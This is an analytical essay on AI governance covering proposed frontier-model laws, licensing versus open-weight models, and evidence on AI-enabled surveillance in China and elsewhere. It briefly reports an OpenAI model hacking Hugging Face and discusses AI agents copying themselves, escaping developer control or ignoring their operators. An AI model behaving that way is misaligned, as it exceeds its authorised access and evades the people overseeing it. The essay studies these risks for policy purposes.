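Amodei himself went further in November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlines a law that would give the government much more power over companies like Anthropic. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out its five principles:

1. Companies would assess the risks whenever they begin training a frontier model or start using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
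2. Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would test frontier models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could block a model's release, and could also block its training or internal use.
3. Companies would give embedded evaluators roughly the access that employees have.
4. A speed limit would prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves itself without human involvement. For example, companies might have to wait before using a much more capable model to help build the next one.
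5. The law would moderate how fast AI capabilities advance across the whole industry.

Amodei still opposes a general pause, mainly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. VandeHei and Allen put the waiting period in the fourth principle at 60 to 90 days. The one Anthropic has already adopted voluntarily lasts only 14 days, which suggests that competition limits how much even a willing company will slow down without a law.

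A government could abuse these powers, which puts them in tension with Amodei's warning in June about state power. It could block a model's public release while keeping the model for its own agencies, which would give a few officials the exclusive access that Forethought warns about. It could also threaten to block a company's next model unless the company helped with surveillance. Officials already make demands of AI companies, as the Pentagon did when it wanted to use Anthropic's models for "all lawful purposes".

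As a safeguard, Amodei proposes that blocking should follow a "well-defined administrative process to avoid arbitrary, secretive judgement calls". This would help a company challenge a formal decision, but not an official's quiet hint that a review might take a long time.

### The leaked Anthropic bill

Six weeks before Amodei's essay, Politico had published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress. The draft guarded much more carefully against government abuse. The table compares it with the November principles, using the account in Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

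| | Draft bill (October) | Principles (November) |
|---|---|---|
| Who would test models | Registered evaluators, whom the company could pay | Government agencies or testers they license |
| Who could block a model | A federal court, if the Commerce Department asked | The government, through an administrative process |
| Grounds for blocking | A foreseeable, imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people | An unacceptable risk to the public |
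| What they could block | Release or use | Release, training or internal use |

The danger would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other agency or official could suspend a model. The draft would override some state laws too, including those on public disclosure and incident reporting.

Safety advocates objected strongly to Anthropic's draft bill. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, compares it unfavourably with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that two members of Congress introduced in July. Under Anthropic's draft, the court would decide "without deference" to the Commerce Department or the evaluators, and would have to consider how blocking a model might harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the draft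 did not require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. He thought the draft would probably make court orders against dangerous models harder to get than they are now, because it would also stop states from suspending a model on grounds of catastrophic risk.

Critics also worried about the evaluators, because the draft set no standards for them and let them certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research organisation, predicted that evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The Commerce Department could not set standards later, so fixing the problem would require a new act of Congress.

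Hashim does credit the draft with better provisions than the FRONTIER Act on company security, containment failures and automated AI research. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that one safety group thought an early version of the FRONTIER Act did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, defended the role of the court in a statement that Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026). He said that the power to halt a model is substantial and needs safeguards against abuse. He added that a court should be able to act quickly in an emergency, as it can over dangerous workplaces, but should apply a meaningful standard.

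Mowshowitz replies that the government should block a dangerous model first and argue afterwards, because some AI disasters would be irreversible. Even the workplace law that Cimino cites lets the government obtain a temporary order before the employer can respond. Mowshowitz also notes that the government already blocks models first, as it did with Anthropic's in June, but without a proper procedure. A formal power that companies could quickly challenge in court would be better.

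A simple calculation shows why the standard of proof matters so much. Suppose that a model has probability *p* of being dangerous, that releasing a dangerous model does harm *H*, and that blocking a safe one costs *D*. Blocking does more good than harm on average if:

*p* × *H* > (1 − *p*) × *D*, or equivalently *p* > *D* / (*D* + *H*)

If releasing a dangerous model would do 100 times as much harm as delaying a safe one, the government should block a model once the chance that it is dangerous exceeds about 1%. A court that wants proof of an imminent disaster will probably require a much higher chance. But the calculation assumes that the government wants to prevent harm, and a low standard of proof also makes it easier to punish a company that refused to cooperate. To limit both dangers, the law could allow a temporary block that expired after, say, two weeks unless a court renewed it.

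Cimino said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that Anthropic would revise it. Cimino also accepted that the bar for blocking a model must not be so high that nobody ever uses the power. Amodei's November principles are closer to the critics' position on both licensing and blocking.

### Capture, and governments that decline to regulate

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, attacked the November plan from the opposite direction. VandeHei and Allen quote him as calling it "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford and startups can't. Much of the cost of complying is fixed. A cost of $20 million a year would take 0.1% of revenue at a company with annual revenue of $20 billion, but all of it at a company with revenue of $20 million. Sacks thinks the plan would be unworkable for the many businesses that build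 small custom models.

The objection is weaker if the law applies only to frontier models, as Amodei proposes, because most of those businesses would be exempt. It would be stronger if lawmakers extended the rules to smaller models, which some safety advocates also consider dangerous because people can download them and remove the safeguards.

Sacks's position also shows that an elected government may not want to oversee AI, which is a difficulty for supporters of government oversight. PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reports that the technology industry's warnings met "political intransigence in Washington" in September. By the legitimacy argument, Trump and Congress were entitled to leave AI largely unregulated, even if that was a mistake, and the remedy was for voters to replace them.

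Voters have since begun to do so. The Democrats will take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, and a spokesperson for their Senate leader has promised to make AI a top priority. But Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that the Trump administration would veto any AI regulation Congress passed, and that overriding the veto would require Republican votes.

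## The case for spreading AI widely instead of relying on an overseer

Whoever can license or block AI models can also deny them to political opponents, so a would-be autocrat has good reason to take over any body with that power. Some critics of licensing conclude that the public is safer without such a body. They favor many developers and plenty of open-weight models, whose trained parameters (weights) anyone can download and run. Citizens would then have tools nearly as good as the government's, and no official could switch them off.

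The argument for spreading AI widely is about as old as the proposals for licensing it. According to Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers*, OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, asked Congress in 2023 for an agency that could grant and revoke licences for the most capable AI projects. That year Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, argued in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* that restrictions would leave the strongest models to people rich enough to train them or unscrupulous enough to steal them. He thought such groups could become more powerful than any state.

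### The overseer as a prize

In the summer of 2026 the American government acquired something like a licensing power without any new law. On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order stating that it did not authorise mandatory licensing. Ten days later the Commerce Department issued an export-control order that took Anthropic's two best models offline. To get its public model back online, Anthropic agreed to coordinate future launches with the government, among other conditions, according to the law firm Steptoe's column *The Weekly Inference*. OpenAI then limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request, and got approval for a broad launch in July. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) complained that nobody, including the administration, seemed to know what a company had to do to be approved.

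The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) describes how a president could abuse such a system. Before an election, the administration could secretly give the Republican National Committee early access to new models as a "trusted partner" and deny it to the Democrats. It could also hold back one company's model while approving a competitor's in which the president's family had invested. Both examples are hypothetical, but approval without published criteria is easy to abuse because nobody can show that a refusal broke the rules.

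The think tank still wants Congress to let the executive restrict a model temporarily, subject to mandatory disclosure, judicial review and perhaps a congressional override. So the risk of capture may only be a reason to limit an overseer's powers rather than abolish them. The risk also comes mainly from the power to block models, since an autocrat would gain much less from taking over a body that only tests models and publishes the results.

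### Resilience instead of scarcity

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest case for wide access in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They reject nonproliferation, the policy of keeping powerful AI in few hands through licences, export controls or bans on open weights. They prefer resilience, a society's capacity to cope with harm. Nonproliferation relies on one barrier, so if someone leaks a model's weights or finds a much cheaper way to train one, a society that counted on AI staying scarce has little else to protect it. When there are few models, a flaw in one also affects many users, much as worms in the 2000s could spread widely because so many computers ran Microsoft Windows.

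Narayanan and Kapoor support some oversight, including transparency requirements, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. They also want several regulators, ideally competing with each other, so an autocrat would have to capture more than one. But regulators might compete to be lenient, as critics of Anthropic's draft bill predicted private evaluators under the bill would.

In a later Knight First Amendment Institute essay, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan add that nonproliferation tends to expand the state's power. Nuclear weapons require enriched uranium, which is hard to get, but they see no equivalent bottleneck for AI. Advanced chips come closest, yet they argue that restricting chip exports does little to keep dangerous capabilities out of reach for more than a few months. A government serious about keeping AI scarce would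 therefore have to license releases, restrict open weights and perhaps control what researchers publish. People would then demand similar controls on the next powerful technology.

In their earlier paper, Narayanan and Kapoor concede that open releases and competing regulators could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, so they recommend pursuing both cautiously and being ready to change course. They considered catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI pursues harmful goals of its own, by far the most speculative of the risks they discussed. Since then, an OpenAI model has hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Artzi (2026) writes that the hack made the debate over open models more urgent. It also makes loss of control harder to dismiss, though a single break-in does not make catastrophe likely.

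### What citizens could do with an open-weight model

George Orwell argued that tanks favour despotism because they are expensive and hard to make, while muskets and rifles favour democracy. Jay Stanley, an analyst at the American Civil Liberties Union, applies this argument to language models in *Many Are Focused on the Wrong Questions When it Comes to AI* (2025). He thought ChatGPT looked like a tank when it appeared in 2022, but by 2025 smaller and more open models offered some hope that the technology would be more like a musket.

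One of Stanley's examples is a reporter searching through more government records than anyone could read. A leak of a million pages, at 500 words a page, is about 675 million tokens, which a model could read for about $675 at $1 per million tokens. If the newspaper ran an open-weight model on its own machines, no AI company would see the documents, and the government could not order a company to hand them over or to close the newspaper's account. An opposition party could use such a model to compare thousands of public contracts, draft legal challenges, or find security flaws in its own systems before the state's hackers did. Amodei's proposal for equal access to AI would help people only once the government had acted against them, whereas anyone can use an open-weight model at any time.

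But the best open-weight models need a lot of hardware. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* (2026). Even at half a byte each, they would take up 1.4 terabytes of memory, far more than a home computer has. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared models on an index of general ability in September. The best open model was three points behind the best closed model. The best open model that would run on one server was ten points behind, and the best that would run on a single graphics processor was 23 points behind.

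A large newspaper or political party could probably afford a server. Most people would have to rent one from a cloud company, and a government can order cloud companies to stop renting to them. The Trump administration considered banning American cloud companies from doing business with Chinese makers of open models, according to New York Times reporting summarised in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*.

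Citizens who have AI models still lack the state's data. A government can give its models tax records, phone locations and intercepted messages, while citizens can analyse only what the government publishes or somebody leaks. The government also has far more computing power, and police who can seize a newspaper's server and arrest the editor. So wide access helps citizens least under the kind of ruler it is supposed to guard against, and most where the law already opens government records and protects newsrooms.

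### How far behind open models are

In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) measures the gap between open and closed models in days. He takes an open model's score on a common index and finds the first day a publicly available closed model reached it. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177.

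Other measures give longer lags. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, written for the research group Epoch AI, found a gap of six to seven months in hacking. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 tests and found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, perhaps because developers can tune their models to public questions. All these comparisons leave out unreleased models, so a government with early access to those would be further ahead of its citizens than these figures show.

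How much a lag matters depends on the speed of progress. One common measure of ability is the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes half the time. If that length doubles at a steady rate, the best closed model can do tasks longer than the best open one by a factor of:

2^(lag ÷ doubling time)

Mozilla estimated that open models lag closed ones by 4.4 months and that the ability of closed models doubles every 5.5 months, which makes closed models about 1.7 times as capable as open ones. With the same lag, they would be 2.8 times as capable if ability doubled every three months, and 21 times as capable if it doubled every month. The lag might shrink, because open models were improving faster than closed ones on Mozilla's figures, but even a small lag would matter a great deal if AI began to improve very quickly.

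The factor also matters more for some jobs than others. A model good enough to find fraud in a budget remains good enough when the government gets a better one. But a party defending its computers against the state's hackers needs to keep up with the state's latest model.

### Criminals and autocrats can download the models too

Once a developer has released a model's weights, it cannot take them back from criminals. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in October 2026, the open-weight model GLM 5.3 turned public security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before the fixes had reached users, at roughly $1,000 per attack.

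Kapoor and Narayanan reply that defenders can use the same tools and know their own systems better. Programs that are far faster than people at finding software flaws have been freely available for years, and they became standard tools of defence. The Firefox case shows a gap in this reply, because the defenders had found and fixed the flaws but users did not yet have the fixes. Faster updates would help, though Kapoor and Narayanan accept that hospitals, schools and power grids are poorly defended. For biological attacks, they point out that an attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, so governments can screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials whether or not AI is involved. This is sensible, but less reassuring as AI gets better at teaching the practical skill.

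In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, Scott Alexander expects that if hackers with open models did billions of dollars of damage, governments would ban the models long before society collapsed. He offers this as reassurance about hacking, but it is a problem for anyone relying on open models to restrain the state, because a single serious attack could give the government a popular reason to ban them.

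Open weights also help autocrats. Once a secret police force has downloaded an open-weight model such as Kimi, no export-control order can cut it off. Supporters of wide access answer that states can match the leading models within months anyway. This is a good answer for rich, technically advanced states, but a small, poor dictatorship could never have built such a model. Open weights let it read its citizens' messages without a foreign company's permission.

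### Who has the computing power?

Even if everyone can download models, only a few companies can afford to build frontier systems. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) reports that in 2025 these systems cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars and came from five to ten American companies. The computer scientist Boaz Barak worries in Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026) that AI's need for ever larger data centres could make concentrated power the "default path". Atkinson (2025) argues in *Open Shouldn't Mean Exempt* that open models have not really disrupted the companies that dominate the industry.

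Supporters of wide release reply that using a model costs far less than training it, so one release can serve millions of people who could never have built it. According to Mozilla, the price of using a model as good as GPT-4 fell about 60-fold in 45 months. Public money can also pay for training. A Swiss public consortium trained a national model on public supercomputers and released its weights, data and code. But making models cheap to use does not create many developers, and citizens would still depend on a few companies continuing to give away expensive models, or on the state if the models were publicly funded.

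### Dependence on China

On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, seven of the ten models that processed the most text in August 2026 were Chinese and open-weight. China's government could forbid its companies to release any more. It also influences what the models will discuss. DeepSeek's models avoided discussing the Tiananmen Square massacre, and the American company Perplexity retrained one of them to remove the censorship. Stanley (2025), in *Open vs. Closed*, doubts that anyone can be sure how thorough such retraining is, but notes that nobody outside the company could attempt it with a closed model.

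A Chinese ban would not affect models that people had already downloaded. On Raschka's figures, it would have increased the lag in December from about three months to six, and Ergo would have been the best remaining source. The lag could grow after that if American developers have been learning from Chinese releases.

Washington could cut off the supply too. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese AI companies on a trade blacklist in 2025, which would have effectively ended American access without a licence. After the administration revived such ideas in July 2026, companies including Nvidia and Microsoft signed an open letter defending open weights. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatories. The administration backed off for now, but a group of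 dissidents would have had less success than some of the world's richest companies, including Nvidia, which sells the chips that the models run on.

### Can wide access check a state that controls force?

Supporters of an overseer, whether inside or outside government, want an institution that can order a powerful actor to stop, while supporters of wide access rely on large numbers of people being able to investigate, publish and organise. Soviet dissidents did this with copying machines, as Stanley recalls, and AI would let their successors do far more. But exposing an abuse helps only if people with power respond, such as judges, voters or soldiers who decide not to shoot.

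The comparison with muskets fails here because a language model on a laptop can't stop a soldier the way a musket could. Its owner can only use it to identify which law the soldier is breaking. If a ruler had replaced most soldiers and officials with obedient AI, there would be few people left to persuade with that evidence. Citizens could match the state's force only with AI-controlled drones and cyberweapons of their own, and spreading those widely would also arm criminal gangs.

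## Does AI strengthen autocratic governments against their citizens?

The best evidence that AI strengthens autocrats comes from China, where local police bought large amounts of facial recognition software. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) found that police bought more of it after local unrest, and that it then seemed to reduce later unrest. The companies that sold it also developed more software afterward. But the contracts date from 2013 to 2019, before ChatGPT appeared, so the study doesn't show what frontier models would do.

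### Facial recognition and protest in China

The four economists combined data on unrest in China with data on government contracts. They took 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020 from a global database of news reports, covering protests, demands and threats such as calls for a boycott. They searched 2,997,105 contracts published by China's finance ministry for deals with 7,837 Chinese facial recognition companies, and found 28,023 with police and other security agencies. In one, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that could cover at least 30 million people.

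They then compared China's prefectures, which rank between provinces and counties, quarter by quarter. When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much it typically varies), its police bought about 0.2 standard deviations more facial recognition in the next quarter. Purchases rose only slightly before the unrest, so the police seem to have been reacting to it.

A year after buying the AI software, police departments were hiring fewer people and assigning more of their recruits to desk jobs instead of patrols. This is direct evidence that AI can replace some of the police who monitor citizens, though departments still need staff for desk work.

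It is harder to tell whether facial recognition reduces unrest. Police buy it where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make it look as if the software caused protests. To get around this, the economists used the weather, which affects unrest but is outside police control. A storm can keep people at home, while extreme weather can cause hardship that people protest about. The economists used a statistical procedure to find which combinations of 18 weather measurements best predicted unrest, taking into account whether there was unrest elsewhere in China on the same day.

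The economists could then ask whether weather that favours protest led to less unrest where the police already had more facial recognition. In simplified form, their equation was:

unrest = *a* × AI + *b* × weather + *c* × (AI × weather) + other factors

Here "AI" is the amount of facial recognition the police had bought by the previous quarter, and "weather" is how strongly weather conditions favoured unrest. Both are in standard deviations from the average. The estimate of *b* was 0.92 and the estimate of *c* was −0.23. So where police had an average amount of AI, a one-standard-deviation rise in "weather" increased unrest by 0.92 standard deviations. Where they had one standard deviation more AI, the same rise increased unrest by 0.69 standard deviations, about 25% less.

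When police had bought both facial recognition and high-resolution cameras, the reduction was more than half. Cameras alone did not have this effect, which suggests that it matters whether the police can recognise the people they film.

### How far to trust the result

Unlike the weather, the amount of facial recognition in a prefecture depends on police decisions, and a prefecture that buys a lot of it may also have a more capable government or a harsher police force. To check this, the economists looked at AI bought by public bodies such as hospitals, schools and banks, and found that it had no clear effect on unrest. Allowing for police recruitment did not change the main result. These checks help, but they cannot rule out the effect of something the economists did not measure, such as a network of informers set up at the same time.

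The estimate is also imprecise. In the simplest version of the calculation, the true reduction could plausibly range from almost nothing to about half.

The effect appears only when conditions favour unrest. In average weather, one standard deviation more AI was associated with just 0.008 standard deviations less unrest. In the calculation that combined AI with cameras, more of both was associated with about 0.25 standard deviations *more* unrest in average weather. Police probably bought both where unrest was already growing, a source of bias that the study used weather to try to avoid. The study is therefore better evidence that facial recognition dampens surges of unrest than that it reduces unrest overall.

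The weather predicted unrest well only in combination with unrest elsewhere in China, so the method partly measures how national waves of protest spread. Prefectures with a lot of police AI might be less affected by those waves for reasons other than the AI.

The database includes only unrest that news organisations reported. If officials who bought facial recognition also suppressed bad news, unrest would appear to fall when only the coverage had fallen. The economists reply that Chinese censors have generally not targeted news of local unrest, and that the results are similar for protests, demands and threats, which differ in how sensitive they are. These points make suppressed coverage a less likely explanation but do not rule it out.

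Beraja and colleagues think AI supplies part of China's capacity for coercion, but they do not claim that it is the main reason the country is politically stable.

### Repression and innovation

*AI-tocracy* describes how police contracts can help companies innovate in autocracies, which many economists have expected to fall behind in technology because inventors fear that the state will seize what they build. The contracts bring in money and give companies access to government data, such as street video, on which they can train their software. Companies that won their first police contract in a prefecture with recent unrest produced about 10 more software products over the next two years, an increase of roughly 49%. About half of the extra products were for commercial customers.

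The companies that win police contracts might have grown quickly anyway, so the economists compared them with companies that won contracts from other public bodies in places with similar levels of unrest. The police contractors still produced about 10 more products. The gap fell to four after the economists adjusted for company size and contract value, and that result could easily be due to chance. A version that used the weather to predict unrest also gave four, with much less uncertainty. Adjusting for contract value may understate the effect, since money is one of the ways a contract helps. The true effect is probably positive but smaller than the headline figure.

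If so, an autocrat who buys AI to control protest also helps to pay for better AI, some of which he can buy later.

### From public services to arrests

Older digital tools also seem to have helped China's government. *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (Xu 2020) argues that citizens who fear punishment hide what they think, so an autocrat cannot tell committed opponents from people who are merely dissatisfied. He does not know whom to arrest, so he spends money on welfare and other public goods to keep the dissatisfied from joining the committed opponents. Surveillance that identifies those opponents lets him arrest them and spend less on everyone else.

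Xu tested this on the Golden Shield Project, a police surveillance system that different parts of China completed at different times. Its first phase connected population databases to identity checks in hotels, internet cafés and stations. If a blacklisted petitioner booked a ticket to Beijing, the system alerted the local police, who could stop the journey. The second phase added street cameras. Xu compared changes in spending and arrests between counties with a completed system and counties without one, which removes the effect of any differences between the counties that stay constant over time.

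After the first phase, counties with completed systems spent between 4% and 12% more on public security than they otherwise would have. In a comparison of budgets, the increase was about 29 million yuan per county, while welfare spending was about 31 million yuan lower than it would have been. Education spending did not clearly change. Counties that tried out the street cameras had about 0.1 more political prisoners a year, a large increase relative to the average of 0.13 across all counties.

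The counties that Xu counts as finishing the first phase early were in about 40 prefectures whose police had won a ministry award for their work on it, and award-winning police forces may attract more money anyway. However, Xu still found a spending increase of about 7% after reweighting the other counties so that their earlier spending followed the same path. The prisoner figures come from only 4,531 recorded detentions over 12 years, which must be a small fraction of the real number in a country of China's size.

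Xu's results support the claim that better information leads autocrats to repress more. But they also show that a government can do a lot with identity checks and linked databases, most of which involved little or no AI.

The effect on arrests did not last, either. By 2017 the counties with pilot cameras had about as many political prisoners as the others. Xu suggests that the police may already have arrested most dissidents, which would mean that surveillance had succeeded, or that citizens had learned to hide, which would mean that it had stopped working. The data cannot show which explanation is right.

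Surveillance can also work without arrests, by discouraging people from taking part in politics. In a talk, Xu (2022) reported experiments in which surveillance had this effect, supported by a national survey and a natural experiment based on the 2015 Tianjin explosion. Xu added that digital surveillance is unintrusive, so it can spread without much resistance. Chen and Zhan, in *Does digital surveillance boost citizen compliance?*, agree that it makes people in China more compliant, but argue that the effect wears off as people get used to it and reconsider how likely they are to be punished. An autocrat might then need to make some visible arrests to renew the fear.

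### Selling surveillance abroad

A government that cannot develop surveillance AI can buy it. *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2025) documents 1,636 international deals from 2008 to 2021. China was the largest exporter with 250 deals, followed by the United States with 215. China was disproportionately likely to sell surveillance AI to autocracies and weak democracies, by about 22 percentage points after allowing for its sales of other advanced technologies, such as robots. American exports showed no such bias.

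The timing suggests that these buyers wanted the technology for political control. When unrest in an autocracy or weak democracy rose by one standard deviation, the country was 7 to 10 percentage points more likely to buy Chinese surveillance AI that year. There was no such increase in purchases before or after the unrest, and mature democracies did not buy more during unrest.

It is much less clear that the purchases kept anyone in power. Elections became less fair in autocracies and weak democracies that bought Chinese surveillance AI during unrest, but the economists do not claim that the AI caused this. A ruler who has decided to crack down will probably buy whatever might help, and these governments also bought more Chinese weapons during unrest. There was a similar, though less certain, decline in election fairness in countries that bought American surveillance AI.

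The economists also found that 1 of the 21 countries that had bought the most Chinese AI during unrest later became a consolidated democracy, compared with 5 of the 23 that had bought less. But with so few countries, a gap at least that large in the same direction would arise by chance about 11% of the time.

Most of the records come from companies' own announcements, and American companies may not announce sales to autocrats. Such underreporting is unlikely to explain China's bias, because comparing China with other exporters gives similar results when the United States is excluded.

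### The same tools under different governments

*From Democracies to Autocracies* looks at how six systems work in practice. One is Sfera, which Moscow introduced as a way to pay metro fares by face scan. By 2022, police had used it to detain 141 people for taking part in protests. They also arrested former protesters shortly before major holidays, when nobody had yet planned a protest. Another is the Integrated Joint Operations Platform in Xinjiang, which combines Uyghurs' biometric, medical, location and communications data, and even records of second-hand car sales.

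The other four come from countries that hold competitive elections: American number-plate cameras, British facial recognition vans, an Israeli system for choosing military targets in Gaza, and an Amsterdam system for detecting welfare fraud. The researchers found many of the same features that make abuse easier everywhere, such as linked databases and safeguards that users could ignore. They had expected these features to differ sharply between types of government.

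The researchers looked for features that enable abuse and left those that restrain it for later work, so their findings do not mean that the governments are equally dangerous. Officials are known to have formally dismantled only one system, Amsterdam's, after audits found that it was biased.

### What rulers still cannot see

Surveillance may also make the data it collects less reliable. People who know that the government reads their messages will write what it wants to read, and the more they fear punishment, the less their messages reveal about what they think. A model trained on those messages will overestimate how popular the ruler is.

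Officials distort information too. A local official who has failed to calm his district has a strong incentive to report that it is calm. Agencies may also refuse to share records that even a more capable model would need, because sharing them gives up influence and could expose their own misconduct. China's Zero Trust system met this kind of resistance from the officials it monitored.

These objections are stronger for monitoring people's opinions than for tracking where they go. Dissidents can hide their views by praising the ruler online, but they will find it much harder to travel to a protest in Beijing without buying a ticket or passing a camera. And the Xinjiang platform shows that agencies do share their records when a government cares enough.

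AI is therefore likely to help an autocrat find active opponents more than learn what the public thinks. He could be safer from small protests but still be surprised when many people who had hidden their views turn against him at once. East Germany's government, for example, fell in 1989 despite its network of informants.

### AI that feels no fear or loyalty

Veitch (2025) argues in *Algorithmic A-Legality* that AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. These states control people through threats and through loyalty to a nation, party or cause, and neither works on AI agents, which are systems that act with little human supervision. The police cannot frighten an agent into confessing or imprison it, and it may be able to copy itself or move abroad. Veitch adds that if AI makes many workers redundant, rulers will also face more discontented citizens.

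But a ruler does not need fear to control a machine that does what its developers trained it to do. Facial recognition software, for example, has no goals that might lead it to betray him. If a machine does something he doesn't want, he can usually have it retrained or switched off.

Veitch's argument is more convincing for capable agents that their developers cannot fully control. The OpenAI model that hacked Hugging Face shows that even a leading American company has this problem, and a dictatorship with fewer experts would probably find it harder to solve. A cautious autocrat could still rely on simpler tools and keep people in charge of the most important decisions. An agent that ignored him might also be as dangerous to his citizens as one that obeyed him.

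### False alarms

Surveillance systems also make mistakes, and when real targets are rare, even a very accurate system is usually wrong about the people it flags. Suppose a country has 16.4 million people, as East Germany did, and 0.1% of them are active opponents of the government. A system flags 99% of the opponents, but also flags 1% of everyone else:

| | People | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Opponents | 16,400 | 16,236 |
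| Everyone else | 16,383,600 | 163,836 |
| Total | 16,400,000 | 180,072 |

Only 9% of the people flagged are opponents. The system is rarely wrong about any one person, but there are 999 other people for every opponent, so wrongly flagging even 1% of them means about ten false alarms per opponent.

If the police detained everyone on the list, they would detain about 10 innocent people for each opponent. The ruler would benefit if stopping one opponent helped him more than detaining 10 innocent people hurt him. Detaining innocent people can seriously hurt a ruler in a country with independent courts and a free press, because victims can sue and voters may object. It hurts an autocrat much less. He may worry more about the 164 opponents whom the system missed.

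The Xinjiang platform shows how little a government can care about accuracy. *From Democracies to Autocracies* reports that the platform treated arbitrary signs, such as changes in facial expression, as evidence of criminality. Its cameras used advanced AI, but it used simple rules to select people for detention.

Too many mistakes can hurt even an autocrat. Xu notes that large-scale, indiscriminate repression can provoke a backlash and deters people less than targeted repression does. People have little reason to obey if the police punish them regardless of what they do. But the system in this example is far from indiscriminate, because staying out of politics cuts a person's chance of appearing on the list from 99% to 1%. Most people would therefore still have a strong reason to stay out of it.

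The police could also check the list before arresting anyone. At eight hours per person, this would keep about 900 officers, roughly 1% of the Stasi's full-time staff, busy for a year. So false alarms would do little to stop a large police state that needed only one such list. They would be a bigger problem for one that needed a new list every day, or for a small dictatorship with few trained officers.

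### Would frontier models add anything?

A frontier model could do that checking. Suppose it reviewed all 180,072 files, was as accurate as the first system and made mistakes unrelated to the first system's. It would leave 16,074 opponents and 1,638 other people on the list, so about 91% of those listed would be opponents. The actual improvement would be smaller, because both systems would rely on much of the same data and so make some of the same mistakes. If each file contained 100,000 tokens and the model cost $1 per million tokens, the review would cost about $18,000.

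Language models could also improve censorship. The internet monitoring in China's Golden Shield searched for keywords, which people can avoid by using nicknames, sarcasm or historical comparisons. A language model can often identify the meaning anyway. A government can also censor the model itself. DeepSeek's models, for example, are censored on the topic of the Tiananmen Square massacre. Unlike deleting posts, which affects only what people can tell one another, this affects what they learn.

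*From Democracies to Autocracies* argues that AI does not have to be highly capable to enable authoritarian practices. Where police already arrest people using crude rules, a more capable model, such as one that can detect sarcasm, may not change much. It would probably make more difference in a country whose government has plenty of data but too few people to read it.

Researchers could test whether frontier models add to the effect of existing surveillance by repeating Xu's comparison with police forces that already have cameras and linked databases but adopt language models at different times. If protests then fell faster in the places that adopted the models first, and had not already been falling faster there, the models probably contributed. Chinese procurement records from after 2019 might show the adoption dates, if the government still publishes those records. A rise in arrests would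 be weaker evidence, because a government planning a crackdown might buy the models and order the arrests at the same time.

Researchers could test censorship more directly by giving the same posts to a keyword filter, an older machine-learning classifier and a frontier model, and counting how much veiled criticism each found at the same rate of false alarms. A censor would have little reason to pay for the frontier model if it found only slightly more than the older classifier. If it found far more, people who now rely on hints and jokes to criticise their government would find it much harder to get past the censors.

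## Do law and courts restrain democratic governments' use of AI?

Courts, statutes and suppliers' contracts can all limit what a democratic government does with AI. A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon tested these limits in 2026. One court ruled that the government had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism, while another upheld a narrower ban on the company. Neither court decided whether the surveillance Anthropic had refused to allow would be legal, and American law seems to permit some of it.

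### Two exceptions and a deadline

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024. Under Anthropic's terms, the Pentagon could use it for work such as offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which AI could choose a target and attack it without human direction. In July 2025, with both restrictions in place, the Pentagon gave Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set out these facts, which neither side disputes, in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

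That autumn the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful purposes", in the wording of Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*. Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept the two exceptions. It said that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that AI made possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

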